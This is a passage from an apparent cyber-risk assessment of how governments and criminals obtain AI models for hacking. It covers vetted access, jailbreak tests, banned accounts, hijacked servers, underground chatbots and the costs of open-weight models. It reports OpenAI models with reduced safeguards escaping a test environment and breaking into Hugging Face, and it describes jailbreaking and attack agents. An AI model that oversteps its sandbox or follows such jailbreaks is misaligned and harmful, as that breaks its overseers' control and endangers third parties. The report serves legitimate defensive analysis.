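By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. OpenAI told CyberScoop that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The software's owners patched them all.

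These numbers come from companies promoting their own models, and they count flaws found rather than attacks prevented. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. If a partner finds a flaw but does not fix it, anyone else who finds it can still exploit it, so the value of the head start depends on patching.

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance, while independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on have to cope with whatever automated tools turn up. This is a fair criticism of GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals can't apply for, but it applies less to Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos and lets individual maintainers join.

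Glasswing also drew criticism for limiting what its members could tell others. In May 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reports that amid such pressure, Anthropic changed its rules to let members share key information outside the programme.

The criteria leave the developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" and says that no purchase or contract guarantees access. Anthropic says that meeting its listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Developers need some latitude, because a front company could use a precise public checklist to learn what to forge. But the discretion also means that an honest applicant may not know why it was rejected.

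Stolen access is probably the more serious danger. Criminals and spies have already used keys stolen from paying Claude customers, and a stolen key to a vetted account would be worth far more. Both companies have responded by making credentials harder to steal. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic does not allow API keys in its two higher tiers and will end them for Defense Access on 15 December. These measures should stop someone who has only bought a leaked key. They do less against an employee who misuses an approved account or an intruder already inside an approved customer's network.

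The number of approved users will make this harder. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. It already aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and sets no default limit on how many people an approved organisation can include.

A less restricted model can also do damage without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a large site that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI later simulated the episode. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI now recommends that customers run security work in isolated environments and review what the models do.

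### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers set the terms for vetted companies, but a government has more power to contest them, as the Pentagon did with the two bans that Anthropic had kept in place for national security customers.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

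Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each one in a different court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the appeals court in Washington. The California court ruled for the company again in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the California court found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

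The government then told the D.C. Circuit that this ruling had no bearing on the other designation because the two were separate actions under separate statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. According to the law firm, it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a risk.

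Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, so the September ruling stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

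Anthropic has therefore kept its limits, but it may lose the Pentagon as a customer. The dispute shows that a government may refuse to depend on a model whose developer can set conditions on its use. It does not show that Anthropic was holding back an American cyber operation, because neither limit concerned hacking foreign networks. The majority's reasoning could also encourage agencies to demand models that the developer cannot monitor or change after delivery. An "any lawful use" clause would not remove the model's trained refusals, so an agency that wanted help with hacking would also need a differently trained version.

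### Which governments have this route

The United States has the best access because several frontier developers are under its law, and its allies have some access. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that joined Glasswing in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. But Anthropic gave its partners Mythos to defend software, so an allied intelligence service can't assume that it may also use the model for attacks.

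Allies can also lose access easily. The June shutdown of Fable and Mythos came ten days after Glasswing's expansion, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that the government had approved. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the producing country can withdraw access within days, whatever its alliances.

Rival states are unlikely to get access to these models by applying openly. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, which would count heavily against a Chinese or Russian firm. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. China can ask its own developers for less restricted models, but Russia, Iran and North Korea have no frontier developers.

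For a risk assessment, the main consequence is that some states can get capable models with few refusals before criminals can. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Until that happens, a government with a cooperative developer can have a frontier model that rarely refuses, while a criminal has to use a weaker model or one that refuses. No public evidence shows that an agency has such a model for offensive hacking. But OpenAI raised a model's completion rate on advanced hacking requests from 2 to 95 per cent with further training alone, so assessors should assume that a well-connected state can get one. Testing the production model would understate the risk from such a state, even with the filters switched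 off.

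## How criminals use commercial services and underground AI tools

No developer will supply a petty extortionist with a frontier model that rarely refuses. Someone at OC1 or OC2 can open an ordinary account with a commercial service and try to deceive or jailbreak the model. They can also use a stolen key or a server left open to the internet, so that somebody else pays for the access. Or they can pay a forum seller for a chatbot advertised as "uncensored". Each option can fit within a budget of $1,000, but the models available through them vary a great deal.

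Criminals have taken much more interest in AI since 2025. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), a study by a Russian security company, found that AI came up only occasionally on underground forums before then. By June 2026, at least seven forums had threads about AI-powered attacks. Researchers told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics had held criminals back, but that all three barriers were starting to fall.

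### What an ordinary account offers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 with the strongest cyber safeguards it had yet put on a general model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the barriers that a criminal with an ordinary account faces.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak. A fast classifier also checks whether each conversation concerns cybersecurity. If so, a second model assesses what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the numerical activity inside Astra while it writes. When that activity resembles the start of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a separate check determines whether it can continue.

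OpenAI also tracks risk by account, so a user's refused requests still count when they try again. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, suspend it or ban it. It can also apply stricter refusal rules to the account, so that Astra refuses most "dual-use" work, meaning work that both attackers and defenders do.

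A criminal who simply asks for help with an attack will rarely get it. On ordinary access, Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable, and 7.4 per cent of requests to carry out simulated attacks. With the access given to vetted Daybreak Blue customers, it completed 92 and 76.9 per cent respectively. OpenAI designed these tasks to check whether defenders could do their work, so they don't measure how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them.

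OpenAI tested that separately with a fixed set of hostile prompts, written by other AI models that were instructed to get past GPT models' refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

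### Why a refusal rate is not a rate of attacks prevented

Astra stopped 91.5 per cent of the test prompts, but this figure doesn't measure the share of attacks it would stop. OpenAI picked prompts that were unusually hard to refuse. It also ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public service, which would probably have caught some of the prompts that got through. Sol's 59 per cent doesn't measure its everyday performance either, because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat older models.

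The figure also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If a criminal tried ten different prompts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra, at least one would succeed nearly six times out of ten. Real attempts are not independent, since similar prompts tend to fail together and repeated attempts can get an account flagged. OpenAI has a harder test for persistence, in which an attacking model adapts to Astra's answers over several turns. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. It did better than earlier models on this test too, but the test gets harder to pass as the attacker gets more attempts.

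A jailbreak alone is not enough for a successful attack, because a break-in takes many steps and a criminal who gets one forbidden answer still has to complete the rest. A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, so OpenAI has its testers measure how much of the model's ability remains. However, a model that refuses every openly criminal request could still do much of the work if the attacker splits it into innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did.

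The criminal may also try another model after a refusal. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 per cent of the same kind of prompts, so it would be an easier target than Astra. The criminal could also use another company's model or a downloadable one. A refusal prevents an attack only if the criminal gives up or whatever they try next isn't good enough. Measuring how often this happens would require knowing what refused users did afterwards, which OpenAI can't see once they leave its service.

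Safeguards make jailbreaks expensive to find. In one part of its automated search for weaknesses, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older data-centre chip, just to run the model it was testing. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost twenty times the budget of an OC2 operation. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added defences against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

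Petty criminals don't need to invent jailbreaks if they can copy someone else's. When the security company Sophos studied underground forums in 2023, it found many posts about jailbreaks but little sign that users were inventing new ones, according to Cyber Security News. They mostly shared jailbreaks that were already public. These are free to copy, but the model's developer can also find them in public posts and patch them, after which they stop working.

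### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

The best public evidence on what attackers do with a commercial model comes from accounts that Anthropic banned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

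Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 per cent) used AI to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to hide malicious code from security software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the user could automate it, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Over the same period, users asked for less help with malware and phishing and more with work inside a network they had already entered. For example, the use of AI to find valid accounts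 on a victim's systems rose by 8.9 per cent.

A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that someone with little skill can now attempt most of what an expert attempts, though not necessarily as well. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and tools, so a novice who borrowed an expert's tools might have looked more skilled than they were.

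Anthropic could count only the people it caught, and those it missed may well have been more careful. The rise from 33 to 56 per cent is also hard to interpret, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at spotting work inside victims' networks, the share would have risen even if attackers had changed nothing.

The 832 accounts also did not all belong to petty criminals. They included GTG-1002, which had the maximum score of 100. The 67 per cent figure therefore applies to the users Anthropic caught and could study, not to criminals in general.

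The study does show, though, that at least 560 accounts used Claude for malware development in a single year before Anthropic banned them, despite the safeguards of the time. Anthropic has since added filters to its most capable models that block requests for help with tasks such as ransomware development as they arrive, so a criminal trying the same thing in late 2026 would face stronger defences.

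### Stolen keys and hijacked servers

Criminals can also use a model through someone else's account or server without permission, which security researchers call LLMjacking. They can steal an API key or look for a server that runs a model without a password. If they use a stolen key, the developer bills the customer it belongs to, and any ban for abuse applies to that customer. If they use an unprotected server, they take up its owner's computing time.

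Stolen access tends not to last. An unexpected bill or a slow machine may lead the owner to investigate, and they can cancel the key or close off the server within minutes of noticing the theft. The developer may also notice that a customer's use has suddenly changed. A thief therefore needs a steady supply of stolen access. That seems manageable, since the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys.

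The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of one popular program for running models, across more than 130 countries. Criminals constantly look for such servers. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher who put a fake AI server online as a decoy. A public scanning service found it within three hours, and an hour later strangers were probing what it could do. It received more than 113,000 requests over the following month, although only 23 per cent were aimed at AI systems.

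Techzine reports on an operation that the company Pillar Security observed in December 2025 and January 2026, when its decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions. The operators searched for exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and made money from the access. Criminals who can't find an exposed system themselves can therefore pay for access to one.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec published a more worrying case. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec set up a decoy over the summer that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions.

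The tool was an agent, a program that lets a model choose and carry out a series of actions. It used the hijacked model to plan and direct the whole attack. It instructed the model to scan for targets, break into websites through common software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A day later, a different address sent the decoy a request to install mining software.

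Over the monitoring period, Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models, testing stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The volume of traffic is therefore better evidence of attempts to get access than of AI-driven attacks.

Other companies have seen similar tools. In March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded someone sending an exposed server the instructions for an autonomous security-testing agent aimed at a third party's live website. In June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool.

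These cases show that criminals want to use stolen computing power to run autonomous attacks, but they are weaker evidence that such attacks work. Symantec's decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so nobody learned how far the agent would have got with a real model.

The usefulness of stolen access would depend heavily on which model the thief found. An open server runs whatever its owner installed, which on a hobbyist's machine is probably a small open-weight model. Such a model may well lose track of a complicated break-in long before the hundred-thousandth step. A company's poorly protected gateway might give access to one of the best commercial models. That model would still have its safeguards, though the operators of Symantec's tool had included a jailbreak for such cases. Stolen access saves a criminal money, but it doesn't let them choose a frontier model with no refusals.

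Cryptocurrency mining suits criminals who may lose access to a model partway through an attack. The agent can try thousands of poorly defended machines, and it doesn't matter much if it fails on most of them. Such unreliable access is far less useful for breaking into one particular well-defended company.

### "Uncensored" subscriptions, from WormGPT to Luciferus

Buying a subscription takes the least skill. WormGPT, the best-known early product, was a chatbot without the usual restrictions and appeared on underground forums in 2023. Others soon followed, and in a study that year, Sophos found eight other models on offer, along with stolen ChatGPT accounts.

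Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions for sale. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that one ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. The researchers told The Record that the sellers had adapted existing models rather than creating "bespoke models built from the ground up".

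A seller of underground AI tools can put a website in front of an existing model for very little money. The seller writes hidden instructions for how the model should behave, gives the product a menacing name and charges for access. If the underlying model is a commercial service, the product stops working whenever the developer blocks the jailbreak or closes the account. An open-weight model is safer for the seller because no developer can switch it off.

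Luciferus, which Sophos found on a hacking forum in August 2026, seems to follow the second pattern. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller promoted it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The forum advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the product's website charged between $22 and about $47. Buyers could also pay for a private version trained on their own data.

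The seller claimed that Luciferus ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the model was really a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

Sophos used the cheapest Luciferus subscription to request a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The service returned source code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so its test showed that Luciferus would answer a criminal request, but not that the code worked. A simple trojan is also an easy test, since there are many public examples to learn from. Still, a buyer who can't program would get code they could not have written themselves.

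### The service that turned out to be a fake

Other buyers got much less for their money. A December 2026 study of AI and cybersecurity by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found underground sellers charging $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models that they passed off as special hacking AI. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions to such services at $20 to $50 a month.

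The researchers could examine one service closely because its source code had leaked. Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026) reports that the product was an open Mistral model with hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions, and that it drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. It was advertised as able to scan networks automatically and generate viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but it could do neither. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) adds that the service did little more than retell public material.

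More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Most of the others may have recognised a bad product, or they may just have been curious. Even so, if the service charged prices in the range that the researchers found, 200 customers would have brought in between $12,000 and $140,000 for a model that the seller got for free.

One leak can't show how common such frauds are, and sellers whose code has not leaked may offer something better. In June 2026, *Infosecurity Europe* reported a surge in AI crime tools for sale on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026). But buyers have few ways to tell a good tool from a fake before they pay, and little recourse afterwards. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that many forum users' claims about AI remained unproven and that some criminals were still sceptical of it.

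### How much the working tools add

It would be a mistake for assessors to ignore underground AI because of the fakes. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a study of the market, found that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, and that they had taken up fully autonomous hacking less than expected. A plain open-weight model can write a convincing phishing message if it doesn't refuse. A service like Luciferus probably works well enough for that job, even though it lacks functions such as network scanning.

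BI.ZONE concluded in June 2026 that the criminals it studied could not yet fully automate attacks. Positive Technologies and ITMO found models acting autonomously, or nearly so, in only five of 55 documented cases, and some of those five were legitimate searches for flaws or tests that had got out of control. Some criminals are trying anyway. Those behind the agent that Symantec caught had connected a model to about 74 tools for scanning, breaking in and controlling infected machines, far more than the leaked chatbot offered.

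That difference suggests that forum sellers might considerably improve an open-weight model's hacking ability by connecting it to working attack tools or training it on useful data. Putting a website in front of the model doesn't make it better at hacking, and hidden instructions to act like a master hacker don't give it new skills. Neither Luciferus nor the leaked service has been shown to add such tools or training, although the private version of Luciferus promises the training.

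The underlying model is the best guide to what most forum tools can do. An assessor will learn more by testing a strong open-weight model, with its refusals removed and good tools added, than by buying subscriptions on forums. Testing only a commercial model with its safeguards on would not show what people who buy these forum tools can do.

The seller mostly provides convenience. The buyer needs no hardware or setup and has no account that OpenAI or Anthropic can ban, but has to trust an anonymous criminal with a record of whom they plan to attack. Check Point Research found that forum users at every skill level were looking into running open-weight models themselves, which would avoid both the seller and the commercial developers.

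## What it costs a criminal to run an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it takes computing power. A criminal at OC1 has up to $1,000 for a whole operation, and one at OC2 has up to $10,000. The smallest useful models run on a gaming PC, whereas Kimi K3 needs a server that rents for more than $80 an hour, mostly because it takes up more memory.

### How much memory a model needs

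Models usually run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip that also draws the images in video games. To run a model at full speed, the GPUs must hold all its weights in their own memory. The amount they need is roughly:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so it grows as an agent's session gets longer.

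Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold them, leaving only 40 gigabytes for working memory. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that is for a service with many customers, and one criminal could manage with far fewer.

A model with 35 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 17.5 gigabytes of memory. A single gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold it and still have room for a fairly long session.

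Much of Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, consists of small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The GPU marketplace Vast.ai says in its profile *Kimi K3* that the model uses 104 billion parameters at a time, including those in 16 of its 896 experts. Each token therefore takes less than 4 per cent of the computation that it would if the model used every parameter. The design doesn't save memory, though, because the next token may need any of the other experts. Software can move some experts from GPU memory to a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

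### What quantization does to a model's ability

Many developers release their weights at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, the 35-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the numbers less precise and could make the model worse.

Users of Kimi K3 don't face this problem at 4 bits. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot used 4-bit weights while fine-tuning the model and released it in that format, so there is no better 16-bit version that a criminal would need more memory to run.

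Recent tests suggest that reducing smaller models to 4 bits does little harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four coding models on 115 programming-contest problems. Each model could run its code, look at the result and try again. None of the 4-bit versions was significantly less accurate. The largest drop was in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 14 per cent of the problems at 16 bits and about 11 per cent at 4 bits.

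The 4-bit models sometimes solved problems differently. At 16 bits, the smallest Qwen model solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 by testing and revising it. After one type of 4-bit quantization, it solved none without testing and 25 by testing and revising. An attacker can't always test and revise, since a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders.

Quantization reduces a model's performance more on longer tasks because small errors have more time to add up. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tested quantized models on software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each on average. Models stored at around 4 bits did well, but earlier quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, solved at most 72 per cent as many tasks as the original when stored at 3 bits or fewer.

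Kim's own method did better by preserving accuracy on the text the model itself writes during agent sessions. The model solved 47 of the 113 tasks at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and only 33 at 2 bits, compared with 44 for the original. The 2.5-bit version takes up 8.4 gigabytes, which fits on a fairly modest gaming card.

QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a smaller version of Kimi K3 that stores the experts at 2.5 bits, so it fits on one server with eight H200 data-centre cards. Kim's results don't show how well this version works, because they come from a different method and a model about a hundredth of the size.

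There is little evidence on how quantization affects hacking specifically. The best is *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve versions of Qwen models, with 4 billion to 35 billion parameters, on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card. Each version ran as an agent that received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to create a file that made the program crash. It had three tries at each of ten tasks.

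Only four of the tasks were hard enough to distinguish the models. In twelve runs on those tasks, each quantized version succeeded at most one fewer time than its 16-bit original. One 8-bit version succeeded four more times, partly because it ran almost twice as fast and so got further within the two-hour limit. But it succeeded four fewer times on the easier tasks.

García-Carrasco and colleagues did so few runs that they could easily have missed a modest loss of ability. Crashing a program is also only an early step towards breaking into a computer. None of these studies measured how quantization affects an agent over a complete break-in, and Kim's results on long tasks suggest that it would matter most there.

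### What a small local model can do

The best small model García-Carrasco and colleagues tested, the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in eight of its twelve runs on the hard tasks. Models with 4 billion or 9 billion parameters solved none of the hard tasks. The smallest model succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs overall, but two of the easier tasks accepted an empty file as a correct answer.

Small models are improving quickly. Among the 27-billion-parameter models at full precision, Qwen3.5 solved one hard run, while Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 each solved four. However, Qwen3.8 ran out of time in seven of its twelve runs. A 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did as well as the 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation and finished five to seven times faster.

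Penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, come closer to a real attack. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on gaining full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. In that work, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could do this automatically, but Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did poorly, even with human guidance.

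Specialised training can help make up for a model's small size. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a study in which a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to attack simulated networks, ran on a single GPU and performed about as well as much larger commercial models. *xOffense* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for penetration testing, also on one GPU, an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The hardware for this kind of training is therefore cheap to rent, but a petty criminal would also need good training examples and the skill to use them.

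Without such training, smaller models can still struggle. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested two DeepSeek models on ten penetration-testing scenarios. The smaller one, V4 Flash, didn't reach a full exploit in any of them. A criminal with a gaming PC can probably get help with phishing messages, simple malware and known flaws, but for a difficult break-in they would want a larger model on somebody else's hardware.

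### Buying or renting the hardware

Gaming cards became much more expensive in 2026. The RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, suits a 35-billion-parameter model. In September it cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that by November the cheapest air-cooled versions cost at least three times the list price. Graphics card prices in general had risen by 35 per cent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

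The next card down, the RTX 5080, reached $2,000 in October (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). It has only 16 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for the 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Each card costs more than an OC1 attacker's whole budget, and an RTX 5090 would take up at least half of an OC2 attacker's. But many people already own a suitable gaming PC and would pay only for electricity.

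Renting a small graphics card costs very little. On 3 December 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed the RTX 3090, an older 24-gigabyte card, at $0.17 to $0.22 an hour. At the higher price, $1,000 would pay for more than six months of continuous use. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $5,090 would have to run it non-stop for over two and a half years before it became cheaper than renting the 3090 at that price. If the newer card did three times as much work per hour, breaking even would still take more than ten months.

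Kimi K3 is far more expensive to run privately. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a large cluster works out to $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 18 chips would cost at least $540,000, so a petty criminal would have to rent them.

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for the model and long sessions. Each chip rented for about $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the server would cost about $87 an hour. An OC1 attacker could afford to rent it for less than twelve hours and an OC2 attacker for just under five days.

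Older chips are cheaper. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Eighteen H100s would therefore cost between $49 and $64 an hour, but they would be harder to set up because they would normally span several machines. The 2.5-bit version, whose quality is uncertain, would cost about $42 an hour on eight H200s, at the $5.29 per card that the rental company Runpod listed in mid-2026.

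### Paying by the token

A criminal can avoid these hardware costs by using a hosting company, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by the token. Since many customers share the machines, each pays only a small part of the cost of running them.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of using several models for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range. It also compares pairs of models on narrower tasks that both models always solved.

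| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per task solved by both models | Runs that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | $6.12 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 | 840 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have been different. The cost of a run also doesn't reflect how far the model got, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on the range than the Claude models. The cost per task is a fairer comparison because both models in each pair succeeded every time. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

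Lebovic found a similar gap in April. One full iteration of the penetration test cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Claude Opus 4.7.

A hundred million tokens can cost so little because most of them are repeats. At every step, an agent sends the model the history of its work, and hosts charge much less for text they have already processed. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives Moonshot's July prices per million tokens as $3 for new input, $0.30 for repeated input and $15 for output. At those prices, a run with 95 million tokens of repeated input, 4 million of new input and 1 million of output would cost about $56.

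The same run would cost much more on a rented server. Moonshot's service produced about 62 tokens a second, so one agent would need around four and a half hours to write a million tokens. If the B300 server ran at the same speed, renting it for that long would cost about $390. A criminal would have to keep about seven agents running constantly before the server became cheaper than paying by the token.

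Running even a small model on one rented card can cost more than using DeepSeek V4-Pro. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B typically used 11 million tokens in 73 minutes on a hard task. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take about 11 hours and cost $29 at Runpod's mid-2026 price for the same type of card. The RTX 3090 rents for much less, but it would have to process the 100 million tokens in under five and a half hours to match DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19. That seems unlikely on a slower card unless it ran several agents at once.

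The gap between the cost of renting GPUs and the cost of buying tokens seems to be widening. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, and attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price customers paid for tokens fell by 39 per cent in one month. Some of that fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models, which criminals can also do.

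### What each option exposes the criminal to

The cheapest option is also the easiest for an outsider to watch.

| Option | Payment trail | Who can monitor it | Who can shut it down | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | Purchase of the card | No outside company | Nobody remotely, though police can seize it | People who already own a suitable card |
| Rented GPUs | An account and payments for each hour | The rental company, to some extent | The rental company | Small models used privately, or large ones kept constantly busy |
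| Hosting company | An account and payments for each token | The host, which receives every request and answer | The host | Occasional use, and most use of large models |

A hosting company can filter requests and ban customers, as the developer of a closed model can. But a ban matters less when the customer can switch to another company that offers the same model. No single host can withdraw DeepSeek V4-Pro from every customer, as OpenAI can with GPT-6 Astra.

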